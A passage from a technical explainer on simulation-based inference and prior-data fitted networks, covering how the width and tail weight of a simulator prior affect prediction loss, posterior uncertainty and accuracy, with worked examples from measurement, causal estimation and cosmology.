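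In these formulas, "near" means having a small divergence from reality, which can be misleading. The divergence is infinite if an environment gives zero probability to something that really happens. A simulator of thrown balls without random noise would be infinitely far from reality after one gust of wind, even if its other predictions were excellent. Random noise in a simulator serves partly to protect against this.

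The bound also concerns predictions of data, and a predictor can forecast data well while inferring the wrong parameters. For the instrument that reads 3 units too high, the divergence from the nearest environment is zero and future readings are easy to predict, but the inferred value is still wrong. The bound therefore covers what the user wants from PFNs, which predict new data, but much less of what the user wants from NPE, which infers parameters.

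When no simulated environment matches the real one, the posterior may also fail to concentrate on the closest simulation, a problem that *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) examines for regression. The bound on total prediction loss still holds in that case.

### Width and tail weight

The term $\log(1/w(\theta))$ depends on the prior's density at the true parameter. We can raise that density far from the centre either by widening the prior or by keeping its variance the same and giving it heavier *tails*, so that its density falls more slowly at large distances. The standard example of a heavy-tailed distribution is Student's t-distribution, whose tails get heavier as a parameter called the degrees of freedom gets smaller. As the degrees of freedom go to infinity, it becomes the normal distribution.

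The table gives $\log_2(1/w(\theta))$ for three priors over a single quantity. Entries are comparable only within a row, and lower is better. With plenty of data, the difference between two entries in a row is the difference in total extra loss, in bits.

| True value | Normal, variance 1 | Normal, variance 9 | Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom, variance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 0.7 |
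| 2 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 12.9 | 4.2 | 8.8 |
| 6 | 27.3 | 5.8 | 11.1 |

Tripling the standard deviation increases the loss by 1.6 bits at the centre and reduces it by more than 21 bits at a true value of 6. The heavy-tailed prior reduces the loss at 6 by about 16 bits. It does slightly better than the narrow normal at the centre and about one bit worse at 2, because its extra tail probability comes from the middle distances. In this calculation, widening the normal prior protects better against a moderate shift. The heavy-tailed prior would do better against a much larger shift, because a normal density eventually falls faster than any Student density.

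### Two theorems about the shape of the prior

Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, study this choice for transformers that learn from examples in their input, as PFNs do. A program draws a task $\theta$ from a prior with density $\pi$ and generates a sequence of $T$ possibly dependent data points from that task. A transformer trains on $N$ such tasks to predict each point from the ones before it, without ever seeing $\theta$. Azizian and Hasan split its error on a new task into two parts, task selection and generalization, and prove a theorem about each.

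Task selection means working out from the data which task is the real one. The theorem assumes an ideal predictor and a true task $\theta^*$ with positive density. It limits how far, on average, the tasks in the posterior differ from the true one:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_\rho(\theta\,\|\,\theta^*)\big] \;\le\; \frac{1+\rho}{(1-\rho)\,T}\,\log\frac{1}{\pi(\theta^*)} + O\!\left(\frac{\log T}{T}\right)$$

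$D_\rho$ is the Rényi divergence, a relative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence with a parameter $\rho$ between 0 and 1. Here it is divided by the number of data points, $T$. The $\log(1/\text{density})$ term appears again, also divided by $T$. The mixture bound limits the total loss over a whole sequence, whereas this theorem describes the posterior after all $T$ points have arrived, which is when most users look at it.

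When a task's true parameter $\theta^*$ is far from the center of the prior, the first term of the bound depends on the prior's tail. The term scales as $(k+1)\log|\theta^*|/T$ under a Student prior with $k$ degrees of freedom, and as $|\theta^*|^2/T$ under a normal prior. Increasing $|\theta^*|$ from 10 to 100 doubles the term under the Student prior and multiplies it by 100 under the normal prior. The rest of the bound hardly depends on the prior and shrinks more slowly as $T$ grows, so the choice of prior matters most when there are few data points or the task is very unusual.

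If the prior gives the true task zero density, an additional term appears, equal to the divergence between the true task and a reference task that the prior includes. This term doesn't shrink with more data, and it corresponds to the structural error in the mixture bound.

The generalization theorem points the other way. A transformer trained on a finite number of tasks can fit those tasks better than it fits the prior they came from, and heavy tails make this gap harder to control. When the guarantee has to hold with high probability, the theorem gives

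$$\text{gap} \;\le\; C\,\delta^{-1/q}\,N^{-1/2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the probability that the guarantee fails, and $q$ is the highest whole-number power of $\|\theta\|$ with a finite average under the prior. The factor $C$ changes slowly with $N$. It is larger for longer sequences, for networks whose outputs change a lot when one input changes, and for data that depend strongly on the task or on earlier data. A Student prior with 3 degrees of freedom has $q = 2$, and one with 10 has lighter tails and $q = 9$. With 1,000 training tasks and a failure probability of one in ten thousand, the factor $1/\delta^{1/q}$ is 100 for the heavier-tailed prior and 2.8 for the lighter-tailed one. For less demanding guarantees, a power of $\log(1/\delta)$ replaces this factor and the difference is smaller.

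A small sample from a heavy-tailed prior may contain no extreme tasks, or one that dominates the average, so the training loss can be a poor estimate of the loss on new tasks. The gap between the two losses shrinks with $\sqrt{N}$, so heavy tails become tolerable when more tasks are simulated. The theorem gives only an upper limit on the gap, so the claim that heavy tails do harm when tasks are few depends on the experiments.

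### Experiments with equal variance and different tails

Azizian and Hasan trained small transformers, similar in design to GPT-2, on three kinds of numerical problem. When comparing tails, they centred every prior on zero and gave it the same variance, so only the shape differed. They used the normal distribution, Student distributions with 3, 5 and 10 degrees of freedom, and generalized normal distributions, in which a parameter controls how quickly the density falls. For every prior, they used the same test tasks, drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 whose centre they moved progressively further from zero. They measured squared error at the context length where it was lowest, and other ways of averaging over the sequence gave similar results.

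The main problem was linear regression with eight unknown coefficients and up to 64 examples per task. When every training step used new tasks, training on the normal prior gave the lowest error at small shifts, and training on the heavy-tailed Student priors gave the lowest error at large ones. The result at small shifts partly follows from the setup, because with no shift the test tasks come from the same normal prior that one of the networks trained on, and for an ideal learner no other prior can give a lower error than the matching one.

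They then fixed the number of training tasks and reused the same tasks throughout training. With few tasks, the heavy-tailed priors lost their advantage at large shifts. The advantage returned as the number of tasks grew, but heavier tails required more tasks. A modeller who can run only a few simulations may therefore gain nothing from heavy tails, even if the real system is unusual.

The generalized normal priors also come in versions with heavier and lighter tails, but they made much less difference in regression, possibly because their density still falls exponentially or faster.

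The next problem was an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a quantity that drifts randomly but keeps returning to a long-run mean. The task parameters set the mean in each of eight dimensions and the speed of return, and the network predicted the next value from up to 32 earlier ones. The simulator kept the speed of return between 0.3 and 0.5 whatever the parameter value, so a large shift mostly meant unfamiliar long-run means. Heavier tails again gave lower errors at large shifts, this time in both families of priors. They raised errors little at small shifts, so the trade-off was weaker than in regression and evidently depends on the problem.

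The third problem tested the part of the generalization theorem about dependent data. In a stochastic Volterra equation, every past value influences the present, and an exponent controls how quickly that influence fades. On unshifted tasks, cutting the training tasks from 5,000 to 500 tripled the error for the process with the longest memory but barely changed it for the process with the shortest. This suggests that simulators with long-range dependence, such as models of weather or markets, need more simulated cases, though the experiment doesn't compare tails.

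Azizian and Hasan also tried to get the benefit of heavy tails without drawing new tasks. They gave more weight to the rare, extreme training tasks, which made the effective prior roughly uniform over the range of the sample. This helped slightly at large shifts with Student priors and made almost no difference with generalized normal priors. Reweighting can only emphasise extreme tasks already in the sample, and generalized normal priors produce few of them.

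### From the ideal predictor to the trained one

The experiments agree with the theorems' predictions, but the theorems probably don't fully explain why. In the regression problem, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. After 63 examples, the exact posterior mean under the normal prior shrinks the coefficients by only about 0.4%, which hardly matters even for a distant task. Azizian and Hasan's comparison of the transformers with ridge regression supports this. Ridge regression computes this posterior mean when its penalty is set correctly, and its error stayed constant across all the shifts.

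An ideal predictor with a normal prior would therefore have coped well with the shifted tasks, given enough examples. The trained transformer did not, so much of its error must come from the network's failure to match the exact posterior on tasks that were rare in training. Longer contexts also reduced the error less as the shift grew, whereas an ideal predictor would use the extra data to overcome a badly placed prior. Heavy tails probably helped mainly by putting some distant tasks into the training set. If so, the advice to practitioners is the same, but the size of the benefit depends on training and can't be calculated from the logarithm in the theorem.

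Azizian and Hasan also tested width itself by changing the variance of a normal prior in the regression problem. Larger variances increased the error on unshifted tasks and made no difference on shifted ones. This is harder to explain, because both the theorem and the argument about training examples predict some benefit far from the centre, as in the table above, where the wide normal prior did best at 4 and 6. A single check on one simple problem is weak evidence against widening in general. Still, these experiments support heavier tails at a fixed variance, not a larger variance. Azizian and Hasan say that their conclusions apply directly to PFNs for tabular data, but they did not train any.

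The mixture bound also depends on a near-ideal learner. Li and Teng (2026) prove in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* that when a network falls slightly short of the optimum, its extra error in a rare environment can grow in proportion to $1/w$ instead of $\log(1/w)$.

Even for an ideal predictor, limiting the total loss does not limit the length of each interval. With a thousand environments, the whole 10 bits can fall on the first prediction, which is enough for the predictor to spread its probability over a range a thousand times wider than someone who knew the environment would need.

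## Why broader simulation can make predictions less certain

The mixture bound limits total log loss, but it doesn't give how much longer the intervals get when someone widens a simulator prior. For the measuring instrument from the earlier examples, a short formula gives this increase.

### One measurement and three widths

The simulator draws a quantity $\theta$ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\tau$, then adds noise of variance 1 to produce a measurement $x$. An ideal network returns the exact posterior, which is also normal:

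$$\theta \mid x \sim N(kx,\, k), \qquad k = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+1}$$

The number $k$ is both the measurement's weight in the estimate and the posterior variance. A wider prior increases $k$, so the estimate follows the measurement more closely and the interval gets longer.

For a fixed true value, the squared error averaged over the noise is $(1-k)^2\theta^2 + k^2$. The first term comes from pulling the estimate towards 0, and the second from the noise that remains in the estimate. The table compares three widths at a true value near the centre and at one far from it. The 95% intervals extend 1.96 posterior standard deviations to each side.

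| Prior standard deviation $\tau$ | Half-width of 95% interval | Squared error, $\theta = 0.5$ | Squared error, $\theta = 3$ | Coverage, $\theta = 0.5$ | Coverage, $\theta = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.20 | 5.80 | 99% | about 0% |
| 1 | 1.39 | 0.31 | 2.50 | 99% | 41% |
| 3 | 1.86 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 96% | 95% |

When the true value is 0.5, the narrowest prior does best. Its intervals are less than half as long as those of the widest prior, its squared error is a quarter as large, and its coverage is still 99%. When the true value is 3, its estimates average 0.6 and its intervals almost never contain the truth. The intervals are equally short in both cases because the posterior variance doesn't depend on the measurement. The only sign of a problem is that a reading of 3 is 2.7 standard deviations from the centre of what the narrow simulator produces.

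The prior with $\tau = 3$ has a lower squared error than the one with $\tau = 1$ whenever the true value is more than about 1.53 from zero. If real values have a standard deviation of 1, only about 13% of them are that far out.

The loss of certainty is also bounded, because $k$ stays below 1 and the half-width below 1.96 however large $\tau$ becomes. Going from $\tau = 1$ to $\tau = 3$ adds 0.47 to the half-width, while going from 3 to 300 adds only 0.10. Once the prior is much wider than the measurement noise, it gives the ideal predictor almost no information, so widening it further makes little difference.

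### More measurements

With $n$ measurements of the same quantity, the posterior variance satisfies

$$\frac{1}{\text{variance}} = n + \frac{1}{\tau^2}$$

The prior therefore has the same effect as $1/\tau^2$ extra measurements, each equal to 0. That is four extra measurements for $\tau = 0.5$, one for $\tau = 1$ and a ninth of one for $\tau = 3$. Real measurements soon outnumber these, and the three half-widths converge. They are 0.52, 0.59 and 0.62 after 10 real measurements, and 0.192, 0.195 and 0.196 after 100.

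As measurements accumulate, the interval widths become similar before coverage recovers for true values far from the centre. With $\tau = 0.5$, a true value of 3 and 100 measurements, the four imaginary measurements of zero still pull the estimate down by 0.12, which is more than half the interval's half-width. Coverage is therefore only 79%.

When there is plenty of data about the quantity being predicted, a wide prior makes an ideal predictor barely less certain. The effect is largest when each case comes with little data, such as a single photograph or one short epidemic.

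### An offset that data cannot remove

Suppose the modeller now worries that the instrument may be badly calibrated. The simulator draws an unknown offset $b$ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\omega^2$, once per case, and adds it to every measurement in that case:

$$x_i = \theta + b + \text{noise}_i$$

Averaging many measurements removes the noise and leaves $\theta + b$. No further measurement with the same instrument can separate the two. The posterior variance of $\theta$ after $n$ measurements is

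$$\frac{\tau^2(\omega^2 + 1/n)}{\tau^2 + \omega^2 + 1/n} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{\tau^2\omega^2}{\tau^2+\omega^2} \quad \text{as } n \to \infty$$

The next table uses $\tau = 3$.

| Measurements | Posterior variance, no offset | Posterior variance, offset with $\omega = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 1.636 |
| 10 | 0.099 | 0.980 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.908 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.900 |

With this offset in the simulator, unlimited data provide exactly as much information as one measurement from an instrument known to be well calibrated. In general, they provide as much as $1/\omega^2$ such measurements, where $\omega$ is the standard deviation of the offset, so even a standard deviation of 0.1 limits the data to the equivalent of 100 measurements.

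The effect of $\tau$ no longer fades either. With $\omega = 1$ and unlimited data, the posterior variances for $\tau = 0.5$, 1 and 3 are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the same as after one measurement without an offset. The data determine the sum $\theta + b$, and the simulator prior determines how it is divided, with a share of $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\omega^2)$ going to $\theta$. If the measurements average 3, a modeller who chose $\tau = 3$ and $\omega = 1$ estimates $\theta$ as 2.7, while one who chose $\tau = 1$ and $\omega = 3$ estimates it as 0.3. Both posteriors have a variance of 0.9, and no amount of data from this instrument would make them agree.

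Many other additions to a simulator add no lasting uncertainty about $\theta$. If a new parameter has no effect on the data and no connection with $\theta$, the posterior for $\theta$ stays the same. If the noise variance is unknown, the scatter of 100 readings gives a fairly good estimate of it. Lasting uncertainty comes from a parameter that changes the data in the same way as $\theta$.

### Four sources of error

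The same distinction arises in causal estimation, where the goal is to measure how much a treatment changes an outcome, such as how much a training programme raises earnings. People who join the programme may differ beforehand from people who don't. A *confounder* is a characteristic, such as education, that affects both whether someone gets the treatment and their outcome. An effect is *identified* if unlimited data of the available kind would determine it.

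Bynum, Puli and colleagues (2025), in *Black Box Causal Inference*, train a network to read a whole dataset and output the effect. A program draws a causal mechanism, generates a dataset from it and calculates the true effect. Let $\phi$ be that effect, $\tilde\phi$ the approximate value that the program uses as the training label, $f(D_N)$ the network's prediction from a dataset of $N$ rows, and $D_\infty$ an unlimited dataset. They prove that the average squared training error has four parts:

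$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde\phi - f(D_N))^2\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\phi-\tilde\phi)^2\big]}_{\text{label error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(D_N) - \mathbb{E}[\phi\mid D_N])^2\big]}_{\text{network error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\phi - \mathbb{E}[\phi\mid D_\infty])^2\big]}_{\text{identification error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbb{E}[\phi\mid D_\infty] - \mathbb{E}[\phi\mid D_N])^2\big]}_{\text{finite-sample error}}$$

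The program can reduce the label error by simulating more people when it calculates the effect, and better training reduces the network error. Finite-sample error falls as the datasets get larger, but identification error remains even with unlimited data.

In the instrument example, the labels are exact and the network is ideal, so only identification error and finite-sample error remain. With $\tau = 3$, $\omega = 1$ and ten measurements, the posterior variance is 0.98, of which 0.90 is identification error and 0.08 is finite-sample error. Without the offset, widening $\tau$ adds only finite-sample error. The offset introduces identification error, which increases with both $\tau$ and $\omega$.

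Bynum and colleagues also tested a broader simulator. In their simulated datasets, the outcome depends on the treatment and the confounder through a randomly drawn function. The functions were decision trees, which produce steps; splines, which are smooth curves through random points; and small neural networks. They trained one predictor on each kind of function and a fourth on an equal mixture of all three. Each dataset had 1,000 rows. The causal structure, the distribution of the confounder and the rule for assigning treatment stayed the same.

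The predictor trained on the mixture kept its accuracy on each kind of function. The decomposition suggests that this is because the confounder was a column in every dataset, so the effect remained identified whatever the function. Broadening could still add finite-sample error, but with 1,000 rows that error would be small. The predictor trained only on splines also did well on trees and small networks, so the average effect may not depend much on the exact shape of the function. But these predictors output a single number, so the experiment can't show whether intervals would have become longer.

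The same paper compares a regression that ignored the confounder with the trained network, which saw it, in a linear simulator with true effects between −1 and 1. The regression had a typical error of 0.98 with 100 rows and 0.95 with 1,000, worse than the error of about 0.58 from always answering zero. The network had a typical error of 0.18 with 100 rows and 0.12 with 1,000.

### Reporting bounds when the data cannot decide

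When a confounder is unrecorded, two mechanisms can produce identical data but imply different treatment effects. Including such mechanisms in the simulator prior adds an offset of the kind described above. *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks* (Javurek, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) starts from this problem. If the hidden confounding is limited to a given strength, even unlimited data yield only a lower and an upper bound on the effect. A network could still output a smooth posterior between the bounds, but its shape would be "purely driven by the prior construction".

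They therefore train a PFN to predict the two bounds. The user supplies a dataset and a limit on the hidden confounding, and the network returns one distribution for the lower bound and another for the upper. For the instrument, the user would assume only that the offset is between −1 and 1. If unlimited measurements averaged 3, the result would be a range from 2 to 4, with no indication that 3 is more likely than 2.

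A network can learn the bounds because the data and the chosen limit determine them. Javurek and colleagues trained one on 10,000 synthetic datasets of 1,024 rows each. On new synthetic data, its 90% intervals contained the true upper bound 90.3% of the time and the true lower bound 89.5% of the time. More data make each bound more certain but leave a gap between them, which depends on the limit the user chose. The method separates uncertainty that data can reduce from uncertainty that rests on an assumption, but it doesn't help users choose the limit.

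### Too wide costs less than too narrow

A modeller rarely knows the right width, so the relative cost of the two possible mistakes matters. Suppose that the real values follow a normal distribution and that the simulator prior has the same centre but $c$ times the standard deviation. Before any data, the expected extra log loss is

$$\ln c + \frac{1}{2c^2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

A prior three times too wide increases the expected log loss by 0.65 nats (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits), and one three times too narrow increases it by 2.90. On a typical real value, the wide prior puts about half the density that the correct prior would, and the narrow one about an eighteenth. At a factor of ten, the increases are 1.8 and 47 nats, because the loss grows with the logarithm of $c$ when the prior is too wide and with the square of $1/c$ when it is too narrow.

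Data increase the ratio further. The table gives the expected extra log loss of the posterior for $\theta$ when the real standard deviation is 1 and each measurement has noise variance 1.

| Measurements | Prior three times too wide | Prior three times too narrow |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | 2.90 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 2.80 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 1.62 |
| 100 | 0.004 | 0.29 |

The wide prior spreads probability over distant values, but the first measurement rules most of them out. The narrow prior has the same effect as nine imaginary measurements of 0, compared with one for the correct prior, so it takes many real measurements to outweigh it.

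With uniform priors, which are common in cosmology, the asymmetry is more extreme. If real values are spread evenly over some range, simulating a range three times as wide raises the expected loss by $\ln 3$, or 1.10 nats, before any data are observed. Simulating a range a third as wide gives zero density to two thirds of the real values, so the expected loss is infinite.

For a network that outputs only a point estimate, the asymmetry between too wide and too narrow a prior can disappear. In this example, the best possible squared error after one measurement is 0.50, and both priors give 0.82. The measurement should get a weight of 0.5, but the wide network gives it 0.9 and the narrow network gives it 0.1. The networks still differ in their predicted uncertainty, because the wide network's posterior variance is 0.90, close to its actual squared error, while the narrow network's is only 0.10.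 After ten measurements, the point estimates differ in accuracy too, with squared errors of 0.098 for the wide network and 0.252 for the narrow one. The argument for erring on the wide side is therefore strongest for users who rely on the predicted uncertainty or have several measurements per case.

### When a wider prior gives a narrower posterior

A wider prior doesn't always give a wider posterior, although it does in the normal example. Suppose the unknown is a success rate, and all ten trials succeed. A flat prior, Beta(1,1), gives a posterior variance of 0.0059. The prior Beta(10,10) is concentrated around one half and has a seventh of the flat prior's variance, but it gives a larger posterior variance of 0.0072.

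The flat prior gives an estimate of 0.92, close enough to the edge of the possible range that there is little room for error on one side. The narrower prior lowers the estimate to 0.67. Because this prior disagrees with the data, the posterior covers values between the two.

With ten trials, the flat prior gives the narrower posterior only when all of them succeed or all of them fail. If success rates followed Beta(10,10), that would happen in about 1% of cases. Averaged over the data that each simulator produces, the posterior variance is 0.0139 under the flat prior and 0.0079 under the Beta(10,10) prior.

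Widening the range of simulations can also reduce uncertainty by including the possibility that the readings are more informative. If a simulator always uses a noise variance of 4, the posterior variance after 100 readings is about 0.04. If the modeller lets the noise variance vary and the real instrument's is 1, the scatter of the readings shows this and the posterior variance falls to about 0.01.

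A weaker claim does hold for every simulator. Suppose a share $w$ of the training cases comes from simulator A and the rest from simulator B, and write $R$ for the lowest achievable average squared error. Then

$$R(\text{mixture}) \;\ge\; w\,R(A) + (1-w)\,R(B)$$

On data from either of two simulators, an ideal predictor for the mixture can at best equal, on average, a predictor made only for that simulator. This also holds for log loss. The mixture predictor comes close when the data reveal which simulator produced them, or when the answer doesn't depend on the simulator. For an individual dataset, its stated interval can be wider or narrower than the specialized predictor's.

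### How much precision uncertain galaxy physics costs

Cosmologists face a version of the offset problem, because galaxies depend on the uncertain physics of stars and black holes as well as on the density and clumpiness of matter. Varying the simulator's recipes for that physics gives a wider posterior than fixing them, but one that better reflects what is known.

An early measurement of the loss of certainty came from CAMELS-SAM, an addition to the CAMELS collection. In *Constraining Cosmology with Machine Learning and Galaxy Clustering*, Perez, Genel and colleagues (2023) ran 1,000 simulations of dark matter in boxes four times as wide as the original ones, then added galaxies with simplified recipes that run much faster than a full simulation of the gas. They varied the two cosmological parameters, two settings for exploding stars and one for black holes. Their networks inferred all five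 from statistics of how the galaxies cluster.

To test how much varying the physics worsened the predictions, they trained another network on galaxies simulated with fixed physics settings. When they reduced every simulated box to the same number of galaxies, fixing the physics made almost no difference. The predicted uncertainty stayed the same for matter density and fell slightly for clumpiness, while the actual errors rose slightly.

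When Perez and colleagues let the number of galaxies vary between boxes, fixing the galaxy physics led to what they call "remarkable improvements", especially for matter density. More matter produces more galaxies above a given mass, but a change in the galaxy physics can do the same. Fixing the physics rules out that second cause, so the number of galaxies becomes a clean signal of matter density. Reducing every box to the same number of galaxies discards much of this information, which would explain why fixing the physics helped so little in that case. Perez and colleagues warn that the improvement from fixed physics may be spurious, since nobody knows the correct galaxy physics.

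More recent work also finds that broader simulation increases uncertainty, though often moderately. *Field-level multi-tracers simulation-based inference of cosmological parameters from 3D maps* (2026) infers the same two parameters from maps of galaxies and hydrogen. Fixing the astrophysics reduced the uncertainties, but the posteriors still contained cosmological information when the astrophysics was free to vary.

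In *Simulation-based inference from the Lyman-alpha forest 1D power spectrum with CAMELS*, Sinigaglia, Iglesias-Navarro and Viel (2026) trained NPE networks on simulations of the Lyman-alpha forest, the pattern of dark lines that hydrogen gas leaves in the light of distant quasars. The simulations came from IllustrisTNG, from SIMBA, or from a broader mix of both codes. Every training set had 950 simulations, so a larger training set can't explain differences between the networks.

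At the greater distances in the study, the average amount of light that gets through is roughly 5–15% lower in SIMBA than in IllustrisTNG, possibly because the two codes are based on different assumptions about ultraviolet light in the early universe. This difference changes the overall strength of the pattern, as does changing the cosmological parameters. Sinigaglia and colleagues rescaled the light in SIMBA to match IllustrisTNG in most runs, but kept the difference in two. One of these, trained on IllustrisTNG and tested on SIMBA, gave severely biased estimates of both parameters. The other, trained on both codes, appears in the table.

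| Trained on | Tested on | Stated uncertainty, matter density | Scatter of actual errors, matter density | Stated uncertainty, clumpiness | Average error, clumpiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IllustrisTNG | IllustrisTNG | 8.1% | 8.0% | 5.8% | 0.3% |
| SIMBA | SIMBA | 9.3% | 11.2% | 7.1% | 2.8% |
| Both, light matched | Both | 8.9% | 8.5% | 7.0% | 0.6% |
| Both, light not matched | Both | 15.3% | 14.8% | 7.8% | 4.2% |
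| IllustrisTNG | SIMBA, light matched | 8.9% | 13.7% | 6.4% | 9.2% |

When the light was matched, training on both codes had little effect on the uncertainty. The stated uncertainty on matter density was 8.9%, between the 8.1% and 9.3% of the two specialised networks. With the mismatch left in, it rose to 15.3%. In one test case the posterior for matter density had two peaks, apparently one for each assumption about the light. This is a real example of the unresolvable offset, although here it takes only two values. Adding a second code, with different recipes for stars and black holes, increased the uncertainty much less than adding one difference that resembles a change in the cosmological parameters.

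The networks also learned nothing about the four parameters for stars and black holes within each code, so their posteriors for these parameters matched the prior. Sinigaglia and colleagues attribute this mainly to the small boxes, in which random variation between simulations outweighs the parameters' effect. Varying the parameters therefore probably added little uncertainty to the predictions in this study, but it could add more in larger boxes. Each test used only 50 simulations, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

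### When the lost certainty was never justified

When widening the prior makes predictions less precise, the lost precision came from an assumption. Whether the loss matters depends on whether that assumption was true. The instrument example shows both cases, this time averaged over many real values, each measured once.

| Real standard deviation | Trained with $\tau = 1$: squared error and coverage of 95% intervals | Trained with $\tau = 3$: squared error and coverage of 95% intervals |
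|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50, 95% | 0.82, 96% |
| 3 | 2.50, 62% | 0.90, 95% |

If real values have a standard deviation of 1, widening the prior discards good information. The squared error rises by 64% and the intervals become a third longer, with hardly any gain in coverage. If the real standard deviation is 3, the narrow predictor's intervals are too short and miss the true value 38% of the time. Widening the prior lengthens the intervals by the same amount in both rows, so only evidence about the real values can show whether the narrow predictor's greater certainty was justified.

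CAMELS-SAM contains an example of false certainty. Galaxies form inside *haloes*, which are dense clumps of dark matter, and haloes are easier to simulate. Perez and colleagues trained a network on haloes alone and then gave it galaxies. Its predicted uncertainty for matter density remained about 4.7%, but its actual error was 21%. A network trained directly on galaxies, with the galaxy physics varied, also had a predicted uncertainty of 4.7%, and its actual error was 6.7%. Here, broader simulation removed most of the error without increasing the predicted uncertainty. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a wider prior, because the halo simulations had no galaxy physics to vary.

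The last row of the Lyman-alpha table is similar. The network trained on IllustrisTNG had a predicted uncertainty of 6.4% for the clumpiness of SIMBA universes, slightly less than the 7.0% from training on both codes. But its estimates were 9.2% too high on average, so someone comparing only the predicted uncertainties would choose the worse network.

The form of a simulator's physical recipes can also make predictions more certain, even when the recipes' parameters vary. *The Cosmological analysis of X-ray cluster surveys VII* (2025) infers cosmological parameters from simulated X-ray observations of galaxy clusters, with four parameters for the effect of stars and black holes on the gas. An older approach describes the gas with empirical formulas, some of whose variable coefficients are hard to distinguish from one another and from the cosmological parameters. The simulation-based posterior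 had no such ambiguities. The paper attributes this to its physical recipes and acknowledges that assuming they are correct "introduces a lot of information". Some of that information is false if no setting of the four parameters reproduces the behavior of the real gas.

Knowing the plausible range of an effect can make estimates much more accurate, provided the range is correct. Bynum and colleagues compared their causal predictor with double machine learning, a standard method that estimates the effect from each dataset separately. With 100 rows per dataset and a recorded confounder, the linear version of the standard method had a typical error of 263, against 0.28 for the trained network. Ignoring predictions outside the range from −2 to 2 reduced the standard method's error to 0.30. With 1,000 rows and the same restriction, the standard method's error was 0.15, against 0.25 for the network.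 Much of the network's advantage on small datasets therefore seems to come from having learned that effects lie between −1 and 1. That range was correct for the test datasets because they came from the training simulator. In a study of a new drug or training programme, someone would have to justify the range.

Sinigaglia and colleagues could match the light in their two codes because they knew its average in both. Astronomers observing the real Lyman-alpha forest have to estimate the average from spectra, and errors in removing the quasar's own light affect that estimate. If they knew the average almost exactly, an uncertainty of 8.9% would be justified. The less precisely they know it, the closer the uncertainty should be to 15.3%. An independent measurement of the average would restore precision that more spectra of the same kind could not. A predictor trained on the wider range could use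 that measurement if its design lets the user supply it after training.

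## What broad simulation costs in training budget and accuracy

Even a perfect network's predictions would include all the extra uncertainty described so far. A real network also deviates from the exact posterior, and widening the simulator prior can increase that error. A wider prior spreads a fixed number of simulations and the network's limited capacity over more cases, so fewer simulations resemble any particular real case.

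### Fewer simulations near each real case

Suppose we divide each of the four ranges of the cosmological box into four equal parts, which makes 256 cells. With 3,000 simulations, each cell gets about 12 on average. If we double all four ranges and keep the cells the same size, there are 4,096 cells and, on average, fewer than one simulation per cell. A predictor that learned each cell separately would have no examples for about half of them.

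Neural networks do better than this because they learn rules that hold across many cells. For the measuring instrument, the ideal estimate is a straight line, and a network that has learned the line needs few examples in any one cell. The harm from dilution therefore depends on how complicated the rule is, so it is hard to say how many simulations are enough. Deistler and colleagues report that most successful applications of simulation-based inference used at least a few thousand simulations. But across 106 published applications, they found no significant correlation between the number of parameters and the number of simulations.

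A wide prior can also produce simulations so extreme that they disrupt training. *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators* (Kelly, Frazier and colleagues, 2026) mentions a model of a single brain cell in which 99.98% of draws from the prior gave partly undefined results. Extreme but finite results are harder to filter out, and a few can dominate the training loss.

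One remedy is to give more weight to simulations that resemble the real data. The weights depend only on the simulated data, not on the parameters that generated the data, so weighting doesn't change the exact posterior for the real data. Any change in the network's estimate must therefore come from how well it was trained.

In one test, Kelly and colleagues compared two networks that inferred the shape of a distribution from 200 points, 5% of them contaminated. The simulated variance differed by many orders of magnitude between some shapes. Both networks had the same correction for contamination and the same budget of 20,000 simulations, but only one used the weights. The weights reduced the typical error from 5.29 to 0.07 and raised the share of 95% intervals that contained the target value from 30% to 85%. On real measurements of tumour growth in four mice, the weights also brought the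 predicted growth curves closer to the observed ones for every mouse, though only barely for one.

The weights also determine how the data are rescaled before training, so when data span many orders of magnitude, better scaling alone might explain much of the gain. The method loses one of NPE's main advantages, because a network focused on one dataset needs retraining for the next.

### Padding the edges of a training box

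*Don't Cut Corners*, the cosmology study by Tirapongprasert and Ho, examines a modest widening that keeps the density flat inside the usual uniform box but adds a tail on each side, so some simulations fall just outside.

Let $W$ be the width of the box in one dimension and $\sigma$ the width of the tails. With Gaussian tails, the two tails together form a complete bell curve whose peak is as high as the flat part. A bell curve has an area of $\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}$ times its height, and the flat part has an area of $W$ times the same height. The chance of landing inside is therefore $1/(1+\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}/W)$ in one dimension. With $d$ parameters, a simulation has to land inside in every dimension, so

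$$\text{share outside} = 1 - \left(1 + \frac{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}{W}\right)^{-d}$$

Solving for $\sigma$ gives their rule for the widest tail that puts at most a share $p$ of the simulations outside:

$$\sigma_{\max} = \frac{W}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\left[(1-p)^{-1/d} - 1\right]$$

The table applies both formulas. The middle columns use tails of 10% of the box width, as in most of the experiments.

| Parameters | Share outside | Left inside, out of 3,000 | Widest tail that keeps half inside |
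|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36% | 1,918 | 16.5% of box width |
| 4 | 59% | 1,226 | 7.5% |
| 8 | 83% | 501 | 3.6% |
| 12 | 93% | 205 | 2.4% |

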